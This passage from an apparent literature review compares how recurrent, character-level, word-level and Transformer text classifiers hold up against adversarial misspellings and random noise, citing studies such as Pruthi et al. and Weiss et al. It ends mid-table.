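A network can also keep the same label when an edit changes the correct one. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) reports such mistakes in networks that had scored 100% on their training data.

Weiss and colleagues used L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying the labels of particular strings and then constructing an automaton that fits them. To check this automaton, they built a second, rough one by dividing the network's hidden states into regions. They then ran the network on strings that the two automata labeled differently. The result either corrected the first automaton or showed that the regions were too coarse.

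One GRU was trained to recognise balanced brackets, with letters allowed between them. It labelled all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, including unbalanced ones made by slightly altering balanced ones. The search nevertheless found a deeply nested, unbalanced string that the GRU accepted. Random sampling found no such string within its 400-second limit.

An LSTM trained on simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found within a few seconds that the LSTM accepted "25.net", which has no "@". Inserting one would give "2@5.net", which has the same form as a valid address in the training language. The LSTM had apparently not learned that deleting the "@" must change the label. A test that allows only label-preserving edits would never reveal this failure.

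Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent", but they also trained a two-layer GRU on each of the seven Tomita grammars and extracted the correct automaton from all seven, in under two seconds each. They succeeded even on grammars 5 and 6, where the one-layer GRU had fallen short. This shows that a GRU can learn to react to the edits that change a string's label, although the extraction doesn't prove that the network agrees with the automaton on every string.

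### Checking a network against a given rule

Weiss and colleagues try to describe the whole network. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, check only whether it satisfies a given rule, such as "never accept these strings". They also use L\*, but check each proposed automaton against the rule straight away. If the automaton breaks the rule on some string, they run the network on that string. If the network also breaks the rule, the search ends. Otherwise, L\* improves the automaton. Once an automaton satisfies the rule, they compare it with the network on random strings.

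The method was tested on 30 networks trained on randomly generated automata, with 138 rules in total. It found mistakes in 109 cases, taking 21 seconds on average. Plain random sampling found mistakes in 122 cases but took 92 seconds on average, and its counterexamples averaged 111 symbols, compared with 11 for the method. The number of mistakes is not surprising, because a network needed only 95% accuracy on its training data to be included.

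Short counterexamples make it easier to see what went wrong. One network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the extracted automaton returned to its starting state after "abce", which suggested that repeating "abce" would produce more errors. The network wrongly accepted every string tested with "abce" repeated up to 100 times before the final "e". Similar repeating patterns appeared in 81 of the 109 cases. So a single mistake often belongs to a large family of mistakes, which a list of separate adversarial examples would not make obvious.

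The same method can test robustness, because the strings within a fixed edit distance of a given string also form a regular language. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs on four simple languages, and all the LSTMs passed. However, the tests allowed only edits chosen so that they wouldn't change the correct label. In one language, the label depends only on whether the length is even, and the edits were substitutions, which don't change the length. In two others, the only edit was to insert a dummy symbol that has no effect on the automaton.

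The guarantee is also statistical. It limits the probability of drawing a mislabelled string at random, but a few damaging edits may remain. The paper defines this probability over all strings in the language's alphabet, which makes the condition very weak. There are about $10^{15}$ strings of 50 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, and only about 2.4 million of them lie within five substitutions of a given string. Even if the network mislabelled all of these, it would easily meet the paper's limit of 1%. The paper's comparison method, random sampling among the edited versions themselves, is more informative.

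### From 0s and 1s to English

The LSTM in Wang and colleagues' test passed on at least 96% of strings, while TextBugger made an LSTM misclassify more than 80% of film reviews. The two results are hard to compare, since TextBugger could change several words and the artificial test allowed only one edit. Edits in the artificial test also can't produce an unknown token or a misspelling that resembles another word, because the alphabet has only two symbols. This difference fits the earlier evidence that text classifiers fail mainly because they lose important words.

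The networks also classified short strings almost perfectly after training on data that followed an exact rule, while the text classifiers in the previous section misclassified between 1% and 38% of unedited texts. A review also repeats its message in several words, so the message can still be clear when one is lost, whereas every symbol in a grammar 5 string affects the label.

Testing both edits that preserve the label and edits that change it carries over more directly to text classification. Almost all attacks on text classifiers use edits that should not change the label, so a classifier could score well by ignoring small changes. It would then miss the difference between "not funny" and "now funny". A fuller test would include pairs like this and require the prediction to change, although people would have to confirm the labels.

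Extracting an automaton from a real text classifier is much harder. Even for the email network, L\* had reached 134 states after about three minutes, and the automaton labelled the training data hardly better than guessing. English also has a far larger vocabulary, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest that context-free grammars, which can describe nested phrases, may suit English better than finite automata. Either kind of model would describe only how the network labels texts, so readers would still have to decide whether a review is really positive.

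## Are character-level recurrent models more robust than word-level ones?

There are reasonable arguments for both answers. When someone misspells "beautiful", a character-level model still receives most of the letters and may recover part of the meaning, while a word-level model loses the word completely. But a word-level model turns nearly every misspelling into the same unknown token, so an attacker gains little by trying a hundred misspellings instead of one. A character-level model receives a different input for each misspelling, and one of them may do much more damage than the rest.

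The answer depends mostly on whether an attacker chooses the edits. In the most relevant test with attacker-chosen edits, a character-level LSTM did much worse than a word-level one. Character-level input usually helps with random typos, but most of that evidence comes from tasks other than text classification or from networks that are only partly comparable.

### Three input formats under the same attack

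Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained bidirectional LSTMs to label film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. The word-only network looked up each word's vector in a dictionary. The character-only network built each word's vector by running a second, smaller LSTM over its letters, so its input was still divided into words. A third network joined the two vectors.

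The attacker could swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one, or replace one with a letter from a neighbouring key. It could change only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and could not change very common words. For one edit, Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed change to a sentence until one altered its label. If they found none, no single allowed edit could change that sentence's label. For two edits, they kept the single edit that lowered the network's confidence most, then tried every allowed change to the remaining words. This greedy search can miss some pairs of edits that change the label, so the true accuracy after two edits may be lower than the measured accuracy.

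The table gives accuracy in per cent after one edit and after two:

| Allowed edits | Word-only | Character-only | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 70.3 | 80.5 |
| Swaps | 64.3 / 53.6 | 53.6 / 42.9 | 63.9 / 52.3 |
| Deletions | 63.7 / 52.7 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 62.8 / 50.8 |
| Keyboard slips | 60.2 / 42.4 | 40.8 / 22.0 | 58.4 / 40.8 |
| Insertions | 60.0 / 43.2 | 33.8 / 14.8 | 57.8 / 39.8 |
| Any of the four | 58.6 / 40.2 | 32.6 / 14.0 | 56.6 / 35.6 |

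A single edit of any kind lowers the word-only network's accuracy by 21 percentage points and the character-only network's by 38. After two edits, the character-only network labels only one sentence in seven correctly, compared with half for random guessing.

The gap between the character-only and word-only networks depends on the kind of edit. The character-only network is 9 points behind before any edits, 11 points behind after one swap, and 26 points behind after one insertion. Swaps hurt the two networks almost equally, and most of the character-only network's extra weakness comes from insertions and keyboard slips.

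The joined network has the highest accuracy on unedited sentences but is slightly less accurate than the word-only network under attack. This difference may be due to chance. All 18 figures for insertions, keyboard slips and "any of the four" are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that Pruthi and colleagues ran these attacks on 500 sentences. If so, the 2-point difference after one edit is ten sentences, and even the 4.6-point difference after two edits isn't conclusive. The 26-point gap between the word-only and character-only networks is far too large to be due to chance.

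### Counting the attacker's options

Pruthi and colleagues explain the result by the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. "Beautiful" has seven inner letters, which allow 6 swaps, 7 deletions, about 30 keyboard slips and about 200 insertions. Each of these is a different input to a character-only network, but almost all of them are the same input to a word-only network. Swaps and deletions produce few different inputs for either network, which fits the smaller gap between the two networks on those edits.

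The word-only network also did worse with insertions than with swaps (43% against 54% after two edits), but in the DeepWordBug results the kind of edit made little difference for a word-level LSTM. This is probably because DeepWordBug makes one random misspelling per word, while Pruthi and colleagues tried every misspelling and could find the few that produce another dictionary word. Swaps also leave some words unchanged, such as "good", whose two inner letters are the same.

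To measure an attacker's options, Pruthi and colleagues define sensitivity as the expected share of edited versions that reach the classifier as different inputs. Their definition includes a word recogniser, a network placed in front of the classifier that guesses which word the writer meant. For a sentence $s$ with edited versions $s'_1$ to $s'_n$,

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right].$$

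Here $W$ is the recogniser, $V$ converts its output into the classifier's input format, $\#_u$ counts the different results, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over sentences.

Suppose an attacker tries ten misspellings of "beautiful", none of which is another word. Suppose also that the recogniser corrects seven of them and passes the other three on unchanged:

| | Different inputs, word-level | Different inputs, character-level |
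|---|---|---|
| Without a recogniser | 1 of 10 (the unknown token) | 10 of 10 |
| With the recogniser | 2 of 10 ("beautiful" and the unknown token) | 4 of 10 ("beautiful" and three misspellings) |

With the recogniser, sensitivity is 20% for the word-level model and 40% for the character-level one. The recogniser has doubled the word-level model's sensitivity from 10%, even though seven of the ten misspellings are now harmless. This is possible because sensitivity counts different inputs, whether or not they do any damage.

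Pruthi and colleagues measured sensitivity by taking one random word per sentence and making every possible edit to it. With a recogniser that passes on the words it can't identify, they found the following values:

| Edits | Word-level (closed vocabulary) | Character-level, joined or word pieces (open vocabulary) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 17.6% | 39.6% |
| Deletions | 19.7% | 35.3% |
| Keyboard slips | 7.3% | 26.9% |
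| Insertions | 0.8% | 19.2% |
| Average of the four | 11.3% | 30.3% |

Insertions have the lowest sensitivity but do the most damage to the character-only network. This can happen because sensitivity is a share of the possible changes, and a word has far more possible insertions than swaps. For a word with 200 possible insertions, the character-only figure of 19.2% is about 38 different inputs, and the word-level figure of 0.8% is about 2. For a word with six possible swaps, the counts are about 2 for character-only and 1 for word-level. These counts are rough because the published values average over words of all lengths.

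The three undefended networks in the accuracy table had no recogniser, and Pruthi and colleagues didn't report sensitivity for them. By definition, though, the character-only network's sensitivity must be close to 100%, because almost every misspelling is a different string.

### Is the character-level network simply a weaker classifier?

A classifier that is inaccurate on unchanged text may also give its correct answers lower probabilities, which would make a small change more likely to overturn them. This could explain part of the character-only network's larger loss of accuracy, since it started at only 70.3%.

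A comparison of two recognisers suggests that the number of inputs matters more. One passes unidentified words to the classifier unchanged, while the other replaces each with the neutral word "a", so that no misspelling reaches the classifier. For the character-only network, the replacement lowered sensitivity from 30.3% to 11.3% and raised accuracy after two edits from 39.8% to 48.4%. For the word-only network, sensitivity stayed at 11.3% and accuracy hardly changed, from 52.4% to 54.0%.

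Without a recogniser, the character-only network lost 80% of its accuracy after two edits, and the word-only network lost 49%. When the recogniser used the neutral word, the losses were 32% and 33%. The character-only network was still less accurate on unedited text, but it no longer lost a larger share of its accuracy once misspellings stopped reaching it.

The evidence has other limits. The standard training set has fewer than 7,000 sentences, which is very little for a network that must learn from them how letters form words. With more data, it might learn vectors that change less when a letter changes. The networks also differed in size. The word-only network used 64 numbers per word and the character-only network used 32, while the joined network had a larger hidden state. Pruthi and colleagues tested only one way of reading characters, and a recurrent network that reads the whole text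 one character at a time might behave differently.

A second study of the same film-review dataset, *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), tested two recurrent classifiers on sentences with keyboard typos chosen to damage BERT rather than the recurrent networks. One classifier used pre-trained word vectors, and the other also used vectors for short strings of characters. With one typo, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 79.0% for words alone and from 85.7% to 79.8% for the combination. With five typos, accuracy was 75.8% and 76.4%, respectively.

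Sun and colleagues conclude that character information makes the network more robust. But the advantage is never more than 0.8 points, or about seven sentences if they used the same 872 as in their main test. The combined network was also already slightly ahead on unedited text. The result does suggest that adding character information does no harm when an attacker can't test edits on the network itself.

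### DeepWordBug's character-level results

The results of Gao and colleagues seem to favour character-level models. With up to 30 edits per text, their word-level LSTM lost 68% of its accuracy on average, while a character-level convolutional network lost only about 48%. However, the two figures come from different importance scores.

The table shows the convolutional network's accuracy in per cent, and compares the two networks' relative losses when the attack uses the replace-one score on both:

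| Dataset | Unedited | Random characters | Chosen characters | Loss, character network | Loss, word LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 90.0 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 66% | 60% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 71.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 58% | 62% |
| DBPedia | 98.4 | 95.8 | 74.9 | 24% | 71% |
| Amazon, full | 61.1 | 51.0 | 25.6 | 58% | 70% |
| Amazon, polarity | 95.2 | 93.4 | 46.4 | 51% | 57% |
| Yelp, full | 63.5 | 52.6 | 27.6 | 57% | 64% |
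| Yelp, polarity | 95.3 | 91.2 | 42.8 | 55% | 61% |
| Enron spam | 95.6 | 85.5 | 76.4 | 20% | 59% |

With the same score, the character-level network loses 49% on average and the LSTM loses 63%. Most of this gap comes from DBPedia and Enron. The median losses are closer, at 56% and 61%, and on AG's News the character-level network loses more than the LSTM.

Even from these figures, we can't tell whether characters are the safer input format, because the two networks also differ in architecture. The character-level one is a convolutional network with nine layers and no recurrence. The attacks also spread their edits differently. Each of the 30 edits against the LSTM turns a different word into the unknown token, but DeepWordBug ranks single characters when it attacks the convolutional network, so several of the 30 edits may fall within one word and leave most other words intact.

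The same edits can also affect a much larger share of the words than of the characters. In an average AG's News item, 30 edits can affect 74% of the words. Gao and colleagues give the average length as 603 characters, so those edits would change only 5% of the characters. That length looks wrong, however, because an item with 41 words would then have almost 15 characters per word. If the true length is about 240 characters, the share is about 12%, still far below 74%.

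DeepWordBug uses few of the options that a character-level model gives an attacker. It selects a character and substitutes a random letter, without checking whether another letter would do more damage. Pruthi and colleagues' search tries every letter. A character-level network could therefore do fairly well against DeepWordBug and still fail against a more thorough search.

In the random-edit tests, the convolutional network did slightly worse than the LSTM, with an average loss of 11% compared with 7%. This comparison is weak evidence because the LSTM's random baseline is doubtful, for the reasons given earlier.

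### What happens without spaces?

Attackers can also change the spaces between words. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) did this to hateful messages to test seven hate-speech classifiers. The four recurrent classifiers were all word-level. One was an LSTM, and the other three were versions of a network that combines convolution with a GRU. The two character-level classifiers, a logistic regression and a simple feed-forward network, used strings of up to five characters.

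When Gröndahl and colleagues removed all the spaces, the four recurrent classifiers' F1 scores on hateful messages fell to zero. F1 is 1 for perfect detection and 0 when a classifier finds none of the messages it should. The character-level classifiers' scores fell only from 0.75 to about 0.55. They fell less because a word-level model receives a message without spaces as one unknown token, while a character-level model still receives most of the same short character strings.

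Gröndahl and colleagues tested changes that they had not tailored to any particular classifier. Adding a space inside each longer word lowered the LSTM's score from 0.70 to 0.42 but had no effect on the character-level classifiers. Typos in the longer words lowered the LSTM's score to 0.40 and the character-level classifiers' scores to 0.60 and 0.55.

These results show a clear weakness of word-level recurrent networks, but they don't show that a character-level recurrent network would avoid it. The character-level classifiers weren't recurrent, and they were trained on Wikipedia comments, while the recurrent ones were trained on tweets. Pruthi and colleagues' character-only LSTM splits the text at spaces before it reads the letters, so with the spaces removed it would have to represent the whole message as a single vector. A network that reads the text as one long string of characters would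 lose only the spaces.

### Random typos favour characters

Suppose a review has eight words that an attacker may misspell, with 150 misspellings for each. The attacker can try eight different inputs on a word-level model and 1,200 on a character-level one. Suppose each input has a 3% chance of changing the word-level model's label, but only a 0.1% chance of changing the character-level model's.

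A random typo is then 30 times as likely to make the word-level model fail. But if the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries every option succeeds with a probability of

$$1 - 0.97^{8} \approx 22\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%$$

against the word-level and the character-level model, respectively. Misspellings of the same word have similar effects in practice, so the real advantage of having more options would be smaller. The example still shows how both expectations from the start of this section can be true at once.

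*On-Device Text Representations Robust To Misspellings via Projections* (Sankar, Ravi and Kozareva, 2019) has the most useful test of random typos in text classification. It compared three bidirectional LSTMs that differed in their input. The first looked up a vector for each whole word. The second kept common words whole but split rarer ones into pieces, and looked up a vector for each piece. The third, called ProSeqo, computed each word's vector from short strings of its characters. A fixed hash function turned these strings into 1,120 bits, and the network added up the learned vectors for the bits that were 1.

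The researchers then misspelled each word with a probability of 20%. Averaged over four datasets, accuracy dropped by about 12% with whole words or word pieces, but by only 3% with ProSeqo. A typo changes few of a word's character strings and therefore few of its bits. Two different words differed in about half of their bits on average, and a misspelling changed only about 11% as many bits as that.

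The exact losses are doubtful because another table in the paper gives smaller ones for what appears to be the same setting. On a set of meeting transcripts, for example, the word-level LSTM loses 15.1% in one table and 4.8 percentage points in the other. The ranking is more reliable, since networks with hashed input lose the least in both tables. But Sankar and colleagues didn't choose edits specifically to fool ProSeqo, and it accepts any spelling, so an attacker would again have many inputs to try.

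Word pieces gave no general advantage over whole words. They held up better under swaps in all nine comparisons, but whole words did better in seven of nine when the researchers mixed the kinds of edit. *RETVec* (2023), a study of ways to turn text into vectors for classifiers, similarly found that splitting text at spaces was more robust to typos than two subword methods.

### Evidence from translation and tagging

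More experiments with random noise exist for machine translation, where recurrent networks were also standard until about 2018. These experiments are only indirect evidence for text classification, because they compare characters with subwords rather than whole words, and because a classifier can often ignore a damaged word that a translation model would have to get right.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems that had learned from correctly spelled text. They swapped two letters in every word of at least four letters, or replaced one letter in every word with a neighbouring key. For natural errors, they replaced words with misspellings that people had actually made, which was possible for about 40% of the German words. The table gives BLEU scores for German, which measure the overlap with human translations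 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Input format | Unedited | Swaps | Keyboard slips | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors built from characters | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| The text as a string of characters | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Subwords | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

The character-based systems did better than the subword system on all three kinds of noise, but none of them produced usable translations. The system in the first row used the same kind of character filters as the news classifier that HotFlip attacked, followed by LSTM layers. It may have had an advantage because it was trained on transcripts of talks, the same kind of text used in the test, while the other two were used ready-made. With natural errors in Czech, most of the difference disappeared, and the subword system scored highest of the three.

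Belinkov and Bisk also tried a character-based format that ignores the order of letters. It averages the vectors of a word's characters, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same input. On French, this system scored 34.3 with or without scrambled letters, while the system with character filters fell from 42.5 to 10.5 after swaps. The averaging system scored about 8 points lower on correct text, however, and it also did worse with keyboard slips (4.3 against 8.3). In a classifier, the same design would make "form" and "from" identical.

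The advantage of character-based models is clearer with lighter noise. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) swapped or replaced letters with a probability of 5% per position. The score of a German–English translation system whose LSTM built word vectors from characters fell from 30.7 to 25.0 with swaps and to 21.7 with replacements. A subword system's score fell from 31.6 to 19.8 and 16.1. Character-based models also did better than subword models at labelling each word in a sentence with its grammatical properties.

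Heigold and colleagues didn't test models that read whole words because they considered such models unsuitable for misspelled text. In one of their examples, scrambling the letters turns ten of the roughly 30 words in a sentence into unknown tokens. This is a strong argument against word-level models when almost every word has a typo, but a weaker one when a review has only one or two.

### Characters gain more from noisy training

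All the results so far come from models trained on correctly spelled text. Training on misspelled text changes the comparison, because a character-level model can learn to treat "beuatiful" and "beautiful" the same way. A word-level model can't learn this for any misspelling missing from its dictionary. As Heigold and colleagues point out, noisy training for such a model amounts to replacing random words with the unknown token, which can at most teach it to depend less on any single word.

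The BLEU scores of their two translation systems before and after noisy training show the difference between characters and subwords:

| Test text | Characters, before | Characters, after | Subwords, before | Subwords, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.7 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 30.4 |
| 5% swaps | 25.0 | 29.2 | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| 5% replacements | 21.7 | 27.1 | 16.1 | 22.5 |
| All inner letters scrambled | 5.4 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 9.4 |

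For swaps and replacements, the two systems gain similar amounts, but the character-based one ends closer to its score on unedited text. With scrambled letters, the character-based system gains 15 points, compared with only 6 for the subword system. The character-based system also loses almost nothing on correct text.

The gains depend on the kind of misspelling in the training data. When Belinkov and Bisk trained their French system with character filters on keyboard slips, its score on text with such slips rose from 8.3 to 38.9, but its score on text with swapped letters stayed at 10.6. Training on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard slips and natural errors gave scores between 31.8 and 37.0 on every kind of text, but lowered the score on correct text by about 6 points.

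Training on artificial typos did little to help models handle natural errors in their experiments. One reason may be that their artificial noise contained no insertions or deletions, while missing letters made up about a third of the German errors they examined by hand. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) included insertions and deletions and found an improvement on natural errors, mainly because of these two kinds of edit.

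Pruthi and colleagues trained their character-only LSTM only on correct text, so it had no chance to learn to handle misspellings. They did train BERT on misspelled sentences, but this hardly helped against edits chosen to cause errors. Such training might help an LSTM more, but good results on random noise don't guarantee that.

### Tests since 2024

Recent comparisons of input formats mostly concern language models. *MambaByte* (2024) comes closest to keeping a recurrent design fixed. It compares two versions of Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, one with subwords as input and one with bytes (a basic Latin letter takes up one byte). They performed similarly on ordinary text when they had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation.

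The test added noise to every second block of 100 words in a collection of books and measured how well each version predicted the clean blocks in between. The subword version got significantly worse relative to the byte version under every kind of noise. This suggests that the byte version's hidden state carries less of the damage into later text. However, the noise was random and the task was to predict text, not classify it.

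Three other studies report the same advantage for bytes or characters, but they also change the architecture. In *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), a byte-based model scored on average 8 points higher on questions with character noise than a subword model trained on the same data. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reports smaller drops in performance than with subwords when 10% of the characters in each word were wrong or missing. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that a byte-based model is more robust to typos. None of the three used edits chosen to cause a particular error.

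No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to change only the input format of an LSTM or GRU classifier and then let an attacker search for the best edits, so the 2019 comparison by Pruthi and colleagues is still the most direct evidence.

### Which format does better, and when?

| Edits and training | Format that does better | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One or two edits, chosen after trying many; training on correct text | Words | Direct, but from one small dataset |
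| Up to 30 edits at chosen places, with random letters | Characters on most datasets | Weak, because the character-level network was not recurrent |
| Missing or added spaces | Characters, if the model doesn't split the text at spaces | Weak for recurrent networks, for the same reason |
| Random typos; training on correct text | Characters | Moderate, with one direct test and support from translation |
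| Random typos; training on similar typos | Characters | Moderate, but only from translation and tagging |

Which model is more robust depends on the number of edits as well as how the attacker chooses them. With one or two edits, a word-level model loses one or two words and can often rely on the others. If nearly every word contains a typo, the word-level model has almost nothing left to use, while a character-level model still has most of the letters. Results at two edits are therefore not enough to tell which model will do better at thirty.

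For a classifier that must handle both ordinary typos and deliberate attacks, joining word and character vectors looks like the best compromise. It gave the highest accuracy on unedited text in both film-review studies, and its accuracy under attack stayed within 5 points of the word-only network's. But two well-chosen edits still reduced its accuracy from 80.5% to 35.6%.

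## Is recurrence the cause, or do other architectures fail in the same way?

Other architectures fail too, so replacing the recurrent network doesn't remove the weakness. BERT, a Transformer with no recurrence, lost more accuracy than a word-level LSTM when the same attacker searched for one or two damaging edits. Most comparisons change something else along with the architecture, so it's harder to say whether recurrence makes the weakness worse.

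A fair test would train the networks on the same texts and use the same input format, so that each network receives a misspelling as the same units. It would allow the same edits and run the same search against each network. Pre-training also matters, because BERT learned from a very large collection of text before it saw any labelled reviews, while many LSTM classifiers learn almost everything from the labelled texts.

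### BERT against the same attacker

Pruthi and colleagues included BERT in the film-review experiment described in the previous section. The sentences, the allowed edits and the search were the same as for their LSTMs, but the input format and the pre-training were different. The table gives accuracy in per cent after one edit and after two:

| Allowed edits | BERT | Word-level LSTM |
|---|---|---|
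| None | 90.3 | 79.2 |
| Swaps | 64.1 / 47.4 | 64.3 / 53.6 |
| Deletions | 59.2 / 39.9 | 63.7 / 52.7 |
| Keyboard slips | 54.3 / 34.9 | 60.2 / 42.4 |
| Insertions | 46.2 / 26.4 | 60.0 / 43.2 |
| Any of the four | 45.8 / 24.6 | 58.6 / 40.2 |

BERT is 11 percentage points more accurate than the LSTM on unedited text. After one adversarial edit of any kind, it is 13 points less accurate than the LSTM, and after two, 16 points less.

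The input format probably explains much of this. BERT keeps common words whole and splits other words into smaller pieces, each with its own vector. "Beautiful" may be a single piece, while "beuatiful" might become "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful". One swap then replaces one input vector with four and shifts every later word by three positions. The pieces can also be misleading, since "be" has nothing to do with beauty. Different misspellings produce different pieces, so the attacker has many inputs to try, as with a character-level LSTM.

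The results for each kind of edit fit this explanation. BERT and the LSTM do equally well after one swap, but BERT scores 14 points lower after one insertion, which gives the attacker far more options.

Pruthi and colleagues also attacked BERT after adding their word recogniser to check its input. When the recogniser replaced every word it couldn't identify with "a", the attacker could produce only the same small number of distinct inputs for BERT as for the LSTMs. This is the closest of their results to a fair test, and it reverses the ranking. After two edits, BERT's accuracy had fallen 20 points to 68.0%, while the word-level LSTM's had fallen 26 points to 54.0%.

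BERT's poor result without the recogniser therefore seems to come from its word pieces rather than its Transformer layers. This doesn't show that Transformers are more robust than LSTMs, because BERT also benefited from pre-training.

BERT was just as fragile on a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Two edits lowered its accuracy on 200 pairs from 89% to 31%, though Pruthi and colleagues didn't test an LSTM on this task.

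Attacks on news items also give no reason to prefer either architecture. On AG's News, Charmer succeeded on nearly every text against BERT, as did HotFlip against an LSTM with character-based word vectors.

### How easily does a network notice typos?

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, compared the recurrent classifier TextRNN with BERT and two later pre-trained Transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews, and pairs of questions from Quora, with 50,000 examples from each source. A program added eight kinds of noise, such as keyboard typos and misplaced spaces, without looking for the most harmful changes.

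One hypothesis for why some kinds of noise do more damage than others is that a model loses more accuracy from noise it could easily learn to recognise. This isn't obvious, because the models tested for accuracy had never seen the noise in training.

To measure how easily a model learns to recognise typos, Zhang and colleagues first gave every training text a random label, 0 or 1, so that its content was no help in predicting the label. They then added typos to some of the texts labelled 1, each with probability $p$. Typos were now the only clue to the label. With $p = 0.01$, about 50 of every 10,000 training texts contain them. After training, the researchers took the test texts labelled 1 and computed

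$$\text{learnability} = \text{accuracy with typos} - \text{accuracy without typos}.$$

A model that hasn't learned to use the typos as a clue scores about 50% both times, so its learnability is about 0. If all the training texts labelled 1 contain typos, a model that has learned the clue labels every text with typos 1 and every text without them 0. It scores 100% and then 0%, which gives a learnability of 1. All four models reached this value at $p = 1$ and differed mainly when $p$ was small. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged learnability over eight values of $p$ from 0.001 to 1, on a scale that gives the small values more weight.

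The table shows these averages for six of the eight kinds of noise on IMDB. Higher numbers mean the model learned the clue from fewer examples.

| Noise | TextRNN | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 1.56 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Added or missing spaces | 0.88 | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Random capitals | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Similar-looking letters | 2.09 | 1.90 | 1.92 | 1.82 |
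| Digits for letters ("qui3t") | 2.46 | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.82 |
| Shuffled words | 0.59 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.74 |

TextRNN's position relative to the other models is consistent across all three datasets for only two kinds of change, keyboard typos and shuffled words. For keyboard typos, its value is always between RoBERTa's, the lowest, and BERT's, the highest. For shuffled words, it always has the lowest value of the four models. That fits the earlier finding that recurrent sentiment classifiers mostly count positive and negative words, since shuffling doesn't change the count. For other changes, TextRNN's position varies. With misplaced spaces, for example, it has the lowest value on IMDB and the highest on Yelp.

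More learnable noise tended to go with larger accuracy losses. Zhang and colleagues paired every model with every kind of noise and ranked the pairs by learnability and by change in accuracy. The correlation between the rankings was −0.64 on IMDB, −0.82 on Yelp and −0.70 on the Quora questions, where −1 would mean that the most learnable noise always did the most damage.

If learnability predicts damage, TextRNN should be about as vulnerable to keyboard typos as the Transformers. The correlations don't test this directly, because they mix differences between models with differences between kinds of noise. Replacing many letters with digits is easy to notice and hard to read for any architecture, and this alone could produce a strong correlation. Zhang and colleagues plot the accuracy losses without listing them for each model, and they say they haven't shown a causal link. The Transformers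 also had pre-training and a different input format, so even a clear gap between them and TextRNN would not have isolated the effect of recurrence.

### ELMo, a pre-trained recurrent model

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) compared ELMo, a pre-trained recurrent model, with the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. ELMo builds a vector for each word from its characters, then runs LSTMs over these vectors in both directions. The comparison covered five tasks, including sorting questions by type and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Moradi and Samwald made up to four random character changes in each text.

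The next table gives scores in per cent, averaged over seven kinds of character change. The scores after edits are calculated from the average losses in the paper.

| Model | Questions: unedited | One edit | Up to four | Sentiment: unedited | One edit | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 74.6 | 72.1 | 92.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 76.0 | 74.2 | 94.0 | 75.6 | 72.1 |
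| XLNet | 92.0 | 75.4 | 72.3 | 93.1 | 76.1 | 71.4 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 87.6 | 76.4 | 70.1 |

ELMo loses the least after one edit, 9 points on questions compared with 16 to 17 for the Transformers. But it also starts lowest, and after one edit all four models are within two points of one another on both tasks, so someone who only needs to classify misspelled text would have little reason to prefer one.

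Moradi and Samwald suggest that ELMo's character-based input helps it with misspellings. That is plausible, but it means this comparison, like the one with BERT, changes both the input format and the architecture.

The size of the losses is also strange. The first random typo lowers the Transformers' scores by 16 to 18 points, and up to three more lower them by only another 2 to 5. If every typo had the same independent chance of causing an error, four would lower BERT's score on questions to about 42%. A loss of 17 points is large for one random typo in a film-review sentence, since the most damaging swap that Pruthi and colleagues could find lowered BERT's score by 26. The scores may therefore be a poor measure of how much damage a typo does in practice.

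Results on word order are another reason not to treat recurrent networks as one group. When Moradi and Samwald rearranged a few neighbouring words, ELMo's score on questions fell from 84.8% to 62.9%, a larger drop than for any of the Transformers. TextRNN was the slowest of Zhang and colleagues' models to learn to recognise when words had been shuffled. The two tests measure different things, but their results don't suggest that recurrent networks all respond to word order in the same way.

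### Convolutional networks on long character sequences

Wood-Doughty and colleagues came closer to changing only the architecture. They gave recurrent and convolutional networks the same texts as the same sequences of characters, without any pre-training on other text. They didn't edit the texts, however, so their results concern clean accuracy only:

| Task | Labels | GRU | Best convolutional network |
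|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 2 | 57.9% | 78.6% |
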